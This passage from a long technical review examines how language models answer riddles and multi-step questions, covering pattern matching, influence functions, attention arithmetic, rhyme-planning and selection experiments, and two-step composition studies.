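It is hard to measure how much of the improvement comes from reasoning. For *Phantom Recall*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's o3 solved 59.7% of them and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. o3 solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed, and missed three that GPT-4o solved. But the models also differ in training, so reasoning may account for only part of the gap. A cleaner test would run the same model with reasoning on and off.

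Thinking models also don't score highest on every kind of trick question. In *BrainBench* (2026), Claude Opus with extended thinking scored highest, at 87%, on questions that tempt the solver into a default assumption. But on questions about negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking scored lowest, at 47%, while the small and much older GPT-4o mini scored highest, at 73%.

The newest models rarely fail simple text questions that have no famous original. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 easy questions, many about pictures, and three close variants of each. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8% on a stricter measure, which required four correct attempts at all four versions. Most wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning improved text answers far more than visual ones.

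Current models would therefore probably do better than most of the nine on altered riddles. But these questions were new, so the models had no memorised answer to mislead them. The thirty riddle pairs would test this prediction directly.

### Text with most of its words replaced

Structure matching is more flexible than recalling a riddle or its type. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, show how flexible it might be. They replaced most or all of the content words in a text, such as nouns and verbs, with random nonsense words. They kept the word order, small words such as "the" and "with", and endings such as "-ed" and "-ing", then asked models to translate the result into ordinary English.

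One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". On its own, this could mean almost anything a man might do to an object. But a model that saw the sentence within a longer nonsense passage translated it as "He dragged a spare chair". The original, from an unpublished text, was "He dragged a second chair".

Another test used a sports article on the day ESPN posted it, so the model couldn't have read it in training. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered that a player had made 88 receptions for 884 yards and that his team was offering him a one-year deal worth $12 million. The numbers had stayed in the text and probably helped the model recognise American football. The model got other details wrong, changing the Steelers to the Giants and seven years of "relative mediocrity" to "steady growth".

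A single real word could change the whole interpretation. Another of the original texts was a recent Reddit post asking whether a kind of Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 translated the nonsense version as a question about MSG in a Chinese grocery. When the researchers restored the word "Netherlands", o3 produced a question about Dutch smoked beef, with nearly the same story as the original. The restored word changed how o3 translated "psive", "gnamp" and "scrourt" throughout the passage.

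The researchers replaced every content word in a passage about law with BLANK. Gemini 3 Pro still identified the subject as federal law overriding state law. Its answer correctly named Massachusetts but referred to cigarette packets instead of hearing-aid labels. The passage comes from a published paper, so some memory of it may have helped.

The same-day and unpublished texts are better evidence against exact recall, because there was no stored copy to retrieve. But they are illustrations, and Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas say that a full account of their results is still to come. Until then, it's hard to know how often the method works, or how often a model writes a fluent passage that has little to do with the original.

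### Is pattern matching an alternative to thinking?

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas argue that people often draw a false contrast when they say that language models "merely" match patterns and don't really think. They think comparisons with search engines or parrots fail to describe what the models do, because nobody can look up "He dwushed a ghanc zawk" in a database.

Their explanation draws on the linguist Adele Goldberg, who argued that a language consists of patterns at many levels. Some are fixed, such as "kick the bucket". Others have gaps, such as "jog someone's memory", and the most general are sentence templates, such as the one behind "Lisa bought Mary a book". Each pattern in a nonsense passage allows many meanings, but far fewer meanings fit all the patterns at once.

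They think human thought works in a similar way, and that pattern matching is part of intelligence. A reader can recognise a blurred word from the sentence around it. Most adults can define an even number, yet they sometimes call 798 odd, presumably because most of its digits are odd. People can also follow strict logic, but the authors suggest they do so using tools such as written numbers, diagrams and language.

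The argument refutes the claim that a system that matches patterns can't be intelligent, but it is less helpful for explaining a particular answer. The models that say Friday is a horse when the cowboy leaves on Monday are matching patterns. On this account, so are the people who say that three days after Friday is Monday. To explain why their answers differ, researchers need to know which pattern each solver matched and why it matched that pattern rather than another.

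The retrieval explanation also risks becoming so flexible that no result could disprove it. One can explain a model's success on a new puzzle by saying it found a similar structure somewhere in its training, and its failure by saying it found a poor match.

Structure matching does rule out some explanations if it makes two further claims. One is that accuracy depends on content. A calculator adds unfamiliar numbers as reliably as familiar ones, because its procedure ignores everything except the digits. A pattern matcher should do worse on problems that are less like common text, even if the logic stays the same. GPT-4's trouble with counting to 29 and the results of Beyer and Reed both fit this claim and are evidence against a procedure that ignores content, at least in those models.

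The other claim is that the ability depends on particular training texts. If so, a model retrained without the texts that have the relevant structure should lose the ability.

Even then, structure matching would explain only where the patterns came from, and a model could still combine them in several ways to solve a riddle. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas describe many partial clues narrowing down the meaning together, which sounds a lot like parallel weighing.

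### Tracing an answer to its training documents

The direct way to test whether a document affected an answer is to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Doing this for millions of documents would take far too much computation. Influence functions, which come from statistics, estimate the result without retraining.

They rely on gradients. The gradient of a text is a list with one number for each weight in the model, and it shows how changing that weight slightly would affect the model's error on the text. If the changes that reduce the error on a training document also make the answer more likely, the document probably helped to produce that answer. The estimate is

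influence of document d on answer a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(a) and g(d) are the gradients of the answer and the document. The Hessian H describes how the slope of the training error changes as the weights move. A single document can't shift the weights far in a direction where the error on everything else rises steeply, so multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces the document's influence in that direction. A positive score means removing the document should make the answer less likely.

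For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would reduce the error, but developers usually stop before that point.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) applied this method to two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 simple mathematical ones, and ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on each response.

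The 500 most influential documents contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Searches of part of the document sample found answers to many of the arithmetic steps, but those documents had not ranked as influential.

Documents that influenced the models' answers to one question about the slope of a line tended to influence their answers to other slope questions with different numbers. Many of the highest-ranked documents showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in a formula. Ruis and colleagues concluded that the models had learned procedures from such documents rather than retrieving answers. That counts against exact recall, but it is close to type matching, because the model still recognises a familiar kind of problem and applies the usual method for it.

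The result was an early sign that models can do more than look up answers. But the questions were easy mathematics, and the result may not extend to riddles, which have no standard formula that a model could learn from a document. The researchers also sampled only a small part of the training data, so they could have missed rare documents that mattered more.

A later experiment casts more doubt on the method. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that Ruis and colleagues hadn't isolated what the models learned from particular training documents. Ruis and colleagues had done a related check during fine-tuning, a later stage of training, and found that removing documents with high influence scores lowered accuracy more than removing random ones. That suggests the scores mean something, but it doesn't show that they identify the text that taught the model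 a given fact.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested this by training small models in pairs. One model in each pair learned from a full set of text, and the other from the same set without the sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or linked two things in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. If only the first model learned the pattern or fact, the removed sentences were probably responsible. The researchers then checked whether influence functions ranked those sentences near the top.

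The results depended on what the model had learned. For one grammatical pattern, which allows "there are few cars" but not "there are all cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences came from the removed group. For reflexive words such as "himself", that share was at most 30%, while an ordinary keyword search reached 100%. For facts, the share was at most 35% on one collection of text and 26% on Wikipedia.

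So a sentence can be necessary for an answer and still rank too low for anyone to notice. This weakens the conclusion that Ruis and colleagues' models didn't use stored answers to the mathematical questions, because the method may have missed the relevant documents. Their comparison is still informative, since the same method found many of the factual answers. But Sindlinger and colleagues used far smaller models and looked at the top ten sentences instead of the top 500 documents, so we can't assume their figures apply to Ruis and colleagues' study.

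The paired models also show that exact recall is not the only way a model can get a fact right. The model trained on Wikipedia correctly answered roughly 660 of the questions about facts that its text supported. Its twin got 261 of these wrong but about 400 right, although the researchers had tried to remove every sentence that mentioned both parts of each fact from its training text. Some of these sentences may have remained because they used other names. The twin could also have used indirect clues, such as which cities appear often in the text, to choose among the possible answers.

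Studies of whether models learn grammar indirectly have had mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and Mahowald, who removed phrases such as "a beautiful five days" from the training text. Their models could still handle the construction, apparently because they had learned from related ones. But Oba and colleagues, who added invented words to the training text, found that models learned how to use them from direct examples but not indirect ones.

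*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used influence functions to look for the texts behind this kind of learning. For 15 grammatical patterns, the researchers found influential sentences that their searches for the pattern itself had missed. Retraining without these sentences lowered accuracy more than retraining without the same number of random sentences. Showing structure matching requires this kind of result, which links an ability to texts that are related to the test but don't contain the answer. The retraining took about 5,700 hours on graphics processors, for models trained on at most about 100 million words. Testing a riddle this way on a leading model would take far more computing time.

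## Could attention be weighing several interpretations at once?

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between words, so if a model gets "cheese" from "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake" in a single forward pass, attention has to bring the three clues together. If the parallel-weighing explanation is right, the model solves the puzzle mostly by combining the clues this way and adding up their support for each possible answer.

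In *Attention Is All You Need*, the formula for attention is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token position. Q holds the queries, K the keys, and V the values, which are the contents that positions pass on. The model makes each table by multiplying the activations by a separate set of learned weights.

QKᵀ gives the match scores for all pairs of positions at once, and d is the length of a query. Without the division by √d, longer queries would produce larger scores, and softmax would often put nearly all the weight on one position. For a position with query q, the weight on position j is

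exp(q·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(q·kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over every position that it can access. Multiplying by V then mixes the values in those proportions.

Attention weights apply to token positions, so no weight stands for an interpretation such as "Friday is a horse". If a model weighs interpretations, it has to do so through the information in the value vectors and how later layers process their weighted sum.

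### How three clues could add up to one answer

Take the cheese puzzle with invented numbers. Suppose the position where the model is about to answer attends equally to the three clues and to nothing else, so each clue gets a weight of one third. Suppose also that earlier layers have added associations to each clue, and we can read these as scores for five words. In a real model, the values have no such labels, and the unembedding matrix turns them into word scores only at the end.

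| Candidate | Value at "cottage" | Value at "Swiss" | Value at "cake" | Total after weighting | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheese | 12 | 12 | 9 | 11 | 95% |
| chocolate | 0 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 5% |
| garden | 15 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0.2% |
| army | 0 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 0.2% |
| coffee | 0 | 0 | 15 | 5 | 0.2% |

"Cheese" is not the strongest association of any single clue, but it gets by far the highest probability when softmax converts the totals into probabilities. A single multiplication produces all five totals, without first trying "garden" and rejecting it because it doesn't go with "Swiss". A real model would score every token in its vocabulary the same way.

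The attention weights still affect the answer. If the match score for "cake" were about two points higher than the other two scores, "cake" would get 80% of the weight and the others 10% each. "Coffee" would then total 12, "chocolate" 10.8 and "cheese" 9.6, and the model would answer "coffee".

### Where plain adding fails

When support from the clues is added up, a word can win without fitting every clue. If "Swiss" and "cake" each gave "chocolate" 18 points instead of 12, its total would rise to 12 and it would beat "cheese", even though nobody says "cottage chocolate".

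A feed-forward layer could fix this by capping what each clue contributes. The expression x − max(0, x − 12) equals x up to 12 and stays at 12 after that. Its max step, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is part of the original transformer design. With this cap on each clue, a word that fits only two clues can total at most 8, while the total for "cheese" stays at 11. The layer would apply the cap to all the candidates at once.

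The umbrella puzzle is harder to explain by adding up associations, because a sum is the same in any order. Attaching the J first and then turning the whole figure leaves the J sticking out of the right-hand side instead of the bottom. Turning the J instead of the D gives a third figure. The instructions for all three contain the same letters and actions, so adding up the associations of "D", "J", "turn" and "attach" gives the same total each time. A model that did only this might still output "umbrella", but it would also do so for the wrong instructions.

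The cowboy riddle has a milder form of the problem. "Friday" can be the horse's name only if "on" means "riding" instead of introducing a date, so the model has to weigh the readings of both words together. If it scored each word separately, it could read "Friday" as a horse and still read "on" as introducing a date.

Transformers can do more than add. Their activations carry information about word order, and a later layer can work on the result of an earlier one. A model could turn the D in one layer and attach the J in the next, but then it would be solving the puzzle mainly by composition.

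### Weighing is not the same as searching

A search tests each candidate and chooses based on the results, so a model that has several candidates is not necessarily searching among them. In the cheese puzzle, a search would test "garden" against "Swiss" and reject it. The capped sum comes close to this, but it never produces a separate result for "garden" that later layers could read.

Weighing several interpretations at once takes very few layers. One layer can attach the associations, another can collect them, and the unembedding matrix scores every word. But all the candidates share the same few thousand numbers, so the more candidates there are, the harder it is for later layers to tell them apart.

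Training can encourage a model to keep several possibilities open. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (2025) describes a model trained to reason in its activations instead of in words. On mathematics problems, its activations represented an average of three to four solution paths at once. Ordinary language models don't get this training, so the result shows only that the architecture allows this kind of reasoning.

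Trying candidates one after another uses up layers much faster. Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers with two parts each, so at most 72 operations in one pass can depend on each other in sequence. If one check took four layers (again an invented figure), the model could try nine candidates before it had to produce a token. It could also test all the candidates in parallel using no more layers than a single test, but then it would have to keep track of which result belongs to which candidate.

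*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar objection from Kambhampati and colleagues, who argued that a system that takes constant time per token "cannot possibly be doing principled reasoning on its own". This is a strong argument against an open-ended search inside one forward pass, because hard puzzles can need any number of tries. It is a much weaker argument against weighing several interpretations at once, which takes the same few steps for every puzzle. Maar and colleagues reply that models may still plan in a simpler way, using rules of thumb, much as people plan their sentences ahead although they are poor planners in general.

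The two explanations predict different mistakes. A model that weighs interpretations together should tend to choose words with strong ties to only some of the clues, and adding a few weak candidates should make little difference. A model that tries candidates one at a time should become less accurate as the number of plausible candidates grows, and it should reject a word that fails one clue, however well the word fits the others.

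Weighing and searching should also look different inside the model. If the model weighs interpretations, several candidates should be active together, and suppressing the strongest should make the model choose the second strongest. If it searches, there should also be a test result for each candidate, and researchers should be able to change the answer by flipping one result.

### Rhymes that the model has not written yet

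The best-known evidence that a model can consider several candidates at once comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, finishes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line before looking for a word that rhymed and made sense.

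To interpret Claude's activations, the researchers trained a second, more readable model to imitate part of Claude. Its units, called features, often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word or a sound. At the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active. In the researchers' reconstruction, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

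The researchers then tested this by changing Claude's activations. Suppressing "rabbit" made the line much more likely to end in "habit", and the words before it changed to fit. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which dropped the comparison that had led up to "rabbit". In another test, they suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from a different poem. Of the tokens where they tried this, only the line break affected the last word. They also injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time, with one of the exceptions ending in "a timid hare".

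Two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit," were active together, and the runner-up took over when the researchers suppressed the leader, as expected if the model weighs candidates in parallel. The evidence for search is weaker because the interventions show that the candidates influence the line but don't isolate a step that checks them against the meaning of the verse. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed the features in the rest or the model doesn't always plan.

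Claude's weights are private, so other researchers have looked for the same thing in open models. Maar and colleagues tested 23 of them, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They averaged the activations for first lines with one rhyme, such as "-ing", and subtracted that average from the average for another rhyme, such as "-ight". Then they added one and a half times the difference to the activations at a single token near the end of the first line. In most models, the second line then ended in the new rhyme about as often as the model's second lines normally rhyme. For example, Gemma 2 9B's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

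Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words in a line lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, even without the line it had to rhyme with. They conclude that this kind of planning is universal, down to models with 1 billion weights.

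That conclusion depends on where the plan is assumed to be. Maar and colleagues changed activations at whichever layer and position gave the strongest effect, and one of the positions was the last word of the first line. Changing the activation there may do little more than change which word the model has to rhyme with.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, separated the two positions. They trained probes to predict the coming rhyme word from the activation at the line break. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, the probes did much better at the line break than at the first word of the second line. They then copied the line-break activation from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another. In Gemma 3 27B, this switched the rhyme in up to 63% of samples, though the 95% interval is wide (48% to 78%) because they used only five pairs of prompts. In every other model, including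 Llama 3.1 70B, the swap had almost no effect. Those models still used the last word of the first line, even where a probe could predict the rhyme from the line break.

In Gemma, Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads. In their strictest test, copying only these heads' outputs switched the rhyme in 57% of samples. Three of the heads put between 95% and 99% of their weight on the last word of the first line. So in this case attention was fetching one word rather than dividing its weight among several possibilities. Any choice among words that rhyme with it must happen elsewhere, perhaps in the feed-forward layers.

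The follow-up studies mostly examine a rhyme sound that many words share, so they provide less evidence than the Claude experiment about competition between particular words. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that models often identify a rhyme in advance but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. It also found clearer planning over short distances. For example, some models have features for an upcoming word such as "accountant" that cause them to write "an" instead of "a", and removing those features changes the output.

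### Choosing from a list

Multiple-choice questions make selection easier to study because the candidates are already in the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, examined Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B on school science questions with four options. They trained a probe on the activation at the end of each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe worked well from the middle layers on. Without retraining, it also picked the right option every time on 100 simple questions about colours.

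A second probe could identify the option the model would choose as soon as the model had read the last option. The answer's letter became readable only shortly before the model wrote it. To separate the two signals, Wong and colleagues shuffled the letters and left the options in place. The early signal still matched the option's position in the list, not its new letter. They describe a two-stage process in which the model first settles on an option and then finds its letter. They report that interventions along the probes' directions also support this account.

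This looks more like search than the rhymes do. Attention doesn't reach later positions, so the signal at the end of option A must come from comparing that option with the question, without using options B, C and D. The model also doesn't need extra layers to test more options, because each option has its own position in the text and its own pass through all the layers. A riddle doesn't list options, so the solver has to come up with the candidates as well as judge them.

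Questions about capital cities are a stricter test, because the model has to recall the candidates from memory. In *From Parameters to Answers*, Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models prompts naming two countries, such as France and Germany, and asked for the capital of one. A model could recall only the capital it needs, or recall both and then select one.

Wei and colleagues first identified the part of the activation that encodes which country the question is about. They changed only that part in layer 26 of the base version of Qwen2.5-3B, which has not been trained as a chat assistant. From that same changed state, they ran the rest of the model twice, pushing the selection in a later layer towards France in one run and Germany in the other. If both capitals were still available, the model should answer Paris in the first run and Berlin in the second.

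The model passed this test on 24 to 28 of 40 questions in one group and 32 to 34 of 44 in another, depending on which later layer was used. The researchers had set a threshold of 60% in advance, and the model met it at three consecutive layers. This is good evidence that the model held two answers and could still have given either.

In a control experiment, changing the activation at the word "first" or "second" in the first layer also changed the answer. But restoring the original choice in later layers brought back the original answer on at most 2 of 40 questions in one group and 1 of 44 in the other. Changing an answer is therefore not enough to show that the model had the other one ready, which is why a more elaborate test was needed.

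The result did not carry over to the three chat-trained models that Wei and colleagues tried. They required each model to pass preliminary checks before the two-run test, and none did. No layer in Qwen qualified. Llama passed at two layers and narrowly missed at a third. Gemma came closest. Changing its selection signal worked on all 104 held-out questions, but it moved the answer more than the control changes did on only 63 of them. Since these models never reached the two-run test, the experiment doesn't show that they lack a selection step. Wei and colleagues conclude that selection of this kind depends on the model and the task.

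### Does the model represent the answers it doesn't give?

If a model compares candidates, its activations might still contain information about the ones it rejects. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for such information in small transformers they had trained to find routes through a network of numbered points. Each puzzle had two correct routes and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. The model had to give only one correct route.

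The researchers measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On short routes, the model's activations before it answered carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, the ratio was 1.45, and the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 60%. A version trained to predict several tokens ahead had a ratio of 1.82 and an accuracy of 85% on the long routes.

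These small models did distinguish a second correct route from a wrong one. But Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured the activations without changing them, so the second route may have played no part in the choice of the first. A model that only marked every point connected to the goal would give the same result.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) ran a stricter study on a general-purpose model, Gemma 4 31B. The model read the rules of a small maze with two branches and rewards at the end, and had to answer only A or B. Sion recorded the activation just before the answer and trained a probe on it to identify the second state on the branch the model was about to reject.

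The mazes came in pairs that differed in the rejected branch, and the probe had to be right about both. It succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs, while picking at random from six candidates would succeed on about 2.8%. A baseline that used only seven features of the text and the model's answer, instead of the activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the path it rejects, because the probe itself may have been at fault. Sion later found that it couldn't even identify states that the prompt explicitly linked to the chosen action. A better probe reached about 69% in exploratory tests, but the maze had only two states at that depth, one on each branch, so knowing the chosen state was enough to identify the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 82%.

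Sion redesigned the maze so that elimination no longer worked. The rejected branch now split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and the reward and dead end swapped places between paired mazes. This time the probe passed its checks. It identified the first state on the chosen branch, out of twelve candidates, 89% of the time, and how that branch continued 76% of the time. For the rejected branch, it was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The difference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.18).

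In the main version, the rules that differed came after the state names that the probe used for comparison, so the activations at those names were identical in both mazes. When the differing rules came earlier, accuracy rose to 70%. A decoder that used only the activations at the names did no better than guessing, so the activation before the answer probably contributed to that accuracy. These later comparisons were exploratory, and Sion argues that they show neither that the model simulates the rejected path nor that it doesn't represent it.

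The elimination problem applies to riddles as well. Suppose a probe detects "weekday" in a model that has just answered that Friday is a horse. The model may have kept the weekday reading under consideration. Or the probe may have learned to infer "weekday" from a horse called Friday because the two usually occur together, in which case its output isn't evidence of what the model considered.

### What the wrong answers look like

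Parasa, Diwan and Srinivasa (2026), in *Riddle Quest*, gave a language model 20 computer-generated riddles and asked for every answer that fitted. They compared its lists with those of a program that searches a dictionary for every concept that matches the clues. On average the model found 56% of the program's answers. It did best on plain descriptions and found only 30% to 45% on metaphorical and poetic riddles. When a riddle has several good answers, a model that weighs many candidates at once might be expected to list more of them.

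The model often treated a riddle as having one correct answer, even though the prompt asked for all of them. It may have had only one candidate, or it may have had others that were active inside the model but rarely appeared in its answers. This second case is possible because softmax turns small differences in score into large differences in probability. A word three points behind the leader gets about a twentieth of its probability, as "chocolate" did in the table. Most riddles in the training text also come with a single answer, which would teach a model to stop after one. The program's list is an imperfect standard too, since the model frequently gave plausible answers that were missing from the dictionary. The study used only 20 riddles and one unnamed model, so it provides weak evidence about whether the model weighs several interpretations at once.

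Three-clue word problems like the cheese one test parallel weighing more directly, because a wrong answer shows which clues influenced the model most. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) used a published set of 144 of these problems. They tested open models at many stages of training, including Pythia (70 million to 12 billion weights) and OLMo 3 (7 billion). For each problem, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to all 144 answer words in the set, rather than letting it write freely.

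The models did poorly on the three problems with reported results. For rocking, wheel and high, which more than 60% of people solve, the answer is "chair". The models preferred "rock", which mostly repeats the first clue. For way, ground and weather, which fewer than 20% of people solve, the answer is "fair" (fairway, fairground, fair weather). The models preferred words such as "air", "snow" and "sky", which belong to the same general topic as the clues but don't form a phrase with each of them.

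Simply adding up the support from each clue would produce these mistakes. "Rock" gets a lot of support from one clue, and "sky" gets a little from several, but nothing checks whether "sky way" or "sky weather" is a phrase. A model that tested each candidate against each clue would have rejected both words. However, the models may not have understood the task, since they had been trained only to continue text and the prompt was an instruction to name the word that connects all three clues.

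The strongest current models may not solve these problems in the same way. They answer cryptic clues, where the most obvious association is usually misleading. They might do this through better associations, by actually testing candidate answers, or by writing out the candidates before they answer.

### The parts have not been found together

Each ingredient of search has some support, but from different tasks. In the rhyme experiment, Claude produced its own candidates, but nobody has isolated a test that it applied to them. In the multiple-choice experiment, the models scored each candidate, but the prompt had supplied the list. The base version of Qwen could hold two capitals and switch between them, but a word in the question determined which one to give, so the model didn't have to work out which was better.

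To solve the riddle about the man who rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, the solver has to consider that "Friday" could be a horse as well as a weekday, check both readings against the three-day stay, and choose the one that fits. None of these experiments used a riddle, so the claim that models search for the answer within a single forward pass rests on an analogy with simpler tasks. The claim that they weigh several interpretations in parallel is more modest and has better support, mainly from the evidence that a model considered both "rabbit" and "habit" as rhymes. But those candidates were single words that share a sound, whereas the two readings of "Friday" change what the whole story is about.

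## Does the model work out intermediate steps without writing them down?

Some puzzles take several steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. In the umbrella puzzle, for example, the solver has to turn the D before attaching the J. If a model solves this by composition, its activations should represent the turned D, even if the model never mentions it in writing. But researchers don't know what a turned D would look like in the activations. They have mostly studied composition with simpler questions, where the intermediate answer is an ordinary word that they know how to look for.

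The usual example is "the capital of the state containing Dallas". The answer is Austin, and the intermediate answer, Texas, appears in neither the question nor the answer. If x is the starting point and f and g are the two steps, the answer is

y = g(f(x))

Here f finds the state that contains a city and g finds the capital of a state, so f(Dallas) = Texas and g(Texas) = Austin.

Two-step questions like this one are convenient for experiments. Researchers can ask about each step separately to check that the model knows both facts. They can also search the activations for "Texas", or replace it with another state and predict exactly how the answer should change. But a model may answer without working out "Texas" first. "Dallas" and "Austin" often appear together in text, so training could have linked "Dallas" and "capital" directly to "Austin".

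### Replacing Texas with California

Lindsey and colleagues ran the best-known test on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced which features led to "Austin". In their reconstruction, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that made Claude more likely to name a capital. Together, the Texas features and the capital-naming features raised the score of "Austin".

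The researchers then checked this in Claude itself by suppressing one group of features at a time. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude continued with words that weren't capitals. So the place and the kind of answer seem to depend on separate features.

Next they replaced the intermediate answer. They asked the same question about Oakland to find the features that represented California. Then they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas question and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". Other swaps worked too, although places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention.

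A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" can't explain this result, because the prompt still contained "Dallas" and nothing in it suggested Sacramento. Claude must be able to take whichever state is active and produce its capital.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut that ran alongside the two steps, so Claude seems to use both at once. Their tracing method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published examples where it had worked. The experiment is strong evidence that a model can work out an intermediate step without writing it down, but it doesn't show how often models do so.

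### Knowing both facts but not the answer

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 18 that each have two steps. One task is to find the opposite of a word and translate it into Spanish (bogus, authentic, auténtico). Another is to go from a film to its director's year of birth (Cape Fear, Martin Scorsese, 1942). A third is to add 100 to a number and double the result (922, 1022, 2044). Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, with no description of the steps.

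The first finding was that models often fail at the combination even when they can do both steps. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after finding it in OpenAI's GPT-3 models. As Khandelwal and Pavlick plot it, the gap is

(items with both steps right but the combination wrong) / (items with both steps right)

If a model can do both steps for 100 items but gets the combination right for 61 of them, its gap is 39%. The table shows how the gap changed with model size and written reasoning, on 100 examples from each of four tasks.

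| Comparison | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o to the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models did better, but each increase in size helped less than the last. The chat-trained version of Llama 3 with 405 billion weights did no better than Llama 3 with 70 billion.

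The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. One of the four tasks asked for the birth year of a book's author, so they could have written down the author's name and then recalled the year. Surprisingly, they still had a gap. OpenAI doesn't publish how o4-mini works, so it's hard to say why its gap was so much smaller than GPT-4o's.

### Two ways to answer the same kind of question

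Khandelwal and Pavlick then examined the combinations that a small Llama 3 model, with 3 billion weights, got right. They kept the 12 tasks that had at least ten such examples. At each layer, they used the logit lens to rank the intermediate answer among all tokens in the vocabulary, and scored it as one divided by its rank, so first place scores 1 and tenth place scores 0.1.

When the model had to find a word's opposite and give it in Spanish, the intermediate answer was easy to see. The English opposite peaked in the middle layers, before the Spanish word replaced it. When the model gave the birth year of a film's director, the year appeared without any sign of the director. Even very similar tasks could differ, as adding 10 and then doubling produced a different pattern from adding 100 and then doubling.

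In 82% of examples, the intermediate answer either reached a score of at least 0.5 or stayed below 0.1 in every layer. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the processing compositional in the first case and direct in the second.

Accuracy barely depended on which kind the model used. Across tasks, the strength of the trace accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). Clear intermediate answers also appeared on many questions the model got wrong. So the model may have "authentic" in its middle layers and still not reach "auténtico", or it may reach "auténtico" without that intermediate step.

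The logit lens can't show whether the model uses the information the lens detects, so Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran an intervention. For example, in one run the model translates the opposite of a word into German. They copied the activation that held the English opposite most clearly into a second run, which had a different word and asked for a translation into Spanish. If the model uses the English opposite, it should now be more likely to give the Spanish translation of the copied one.

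It did, though the effect was modest. On average, the score of the original answer fell by 0.95, while the scores of the copied opposite's Spanish and German translations rose by 0.20 and 0.24. Because the German score also rose, the copied activation must have contained something besides the English opposite, either the finished German word or an instruction to translate into German. In the task of naming the headquarters of a product's maker, the effects were smaller, though they were larger for examples with a visible intermediate answer than for the rest. The evidence that the model uses the intermediate answer is therefore good for opposites but weaker elsewhere.

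The label "direct" is also somewhat uncertain, because the logit lens could miss a director's name if the model stores it in another format. Khandelwal and Pavlick saw broadly the same patterns with a second decoding method, but that method could miss names too.

### Why the film question might not need a director

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for an explanation in the lists of numbers at the two ends of the model. Every input token starts as a list, its embedding, and every possible output token has its own list in the unembedding matrix. In some tasks, one fixed shift takes every input close to its answer:

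u(y) ≈ e(x) + t

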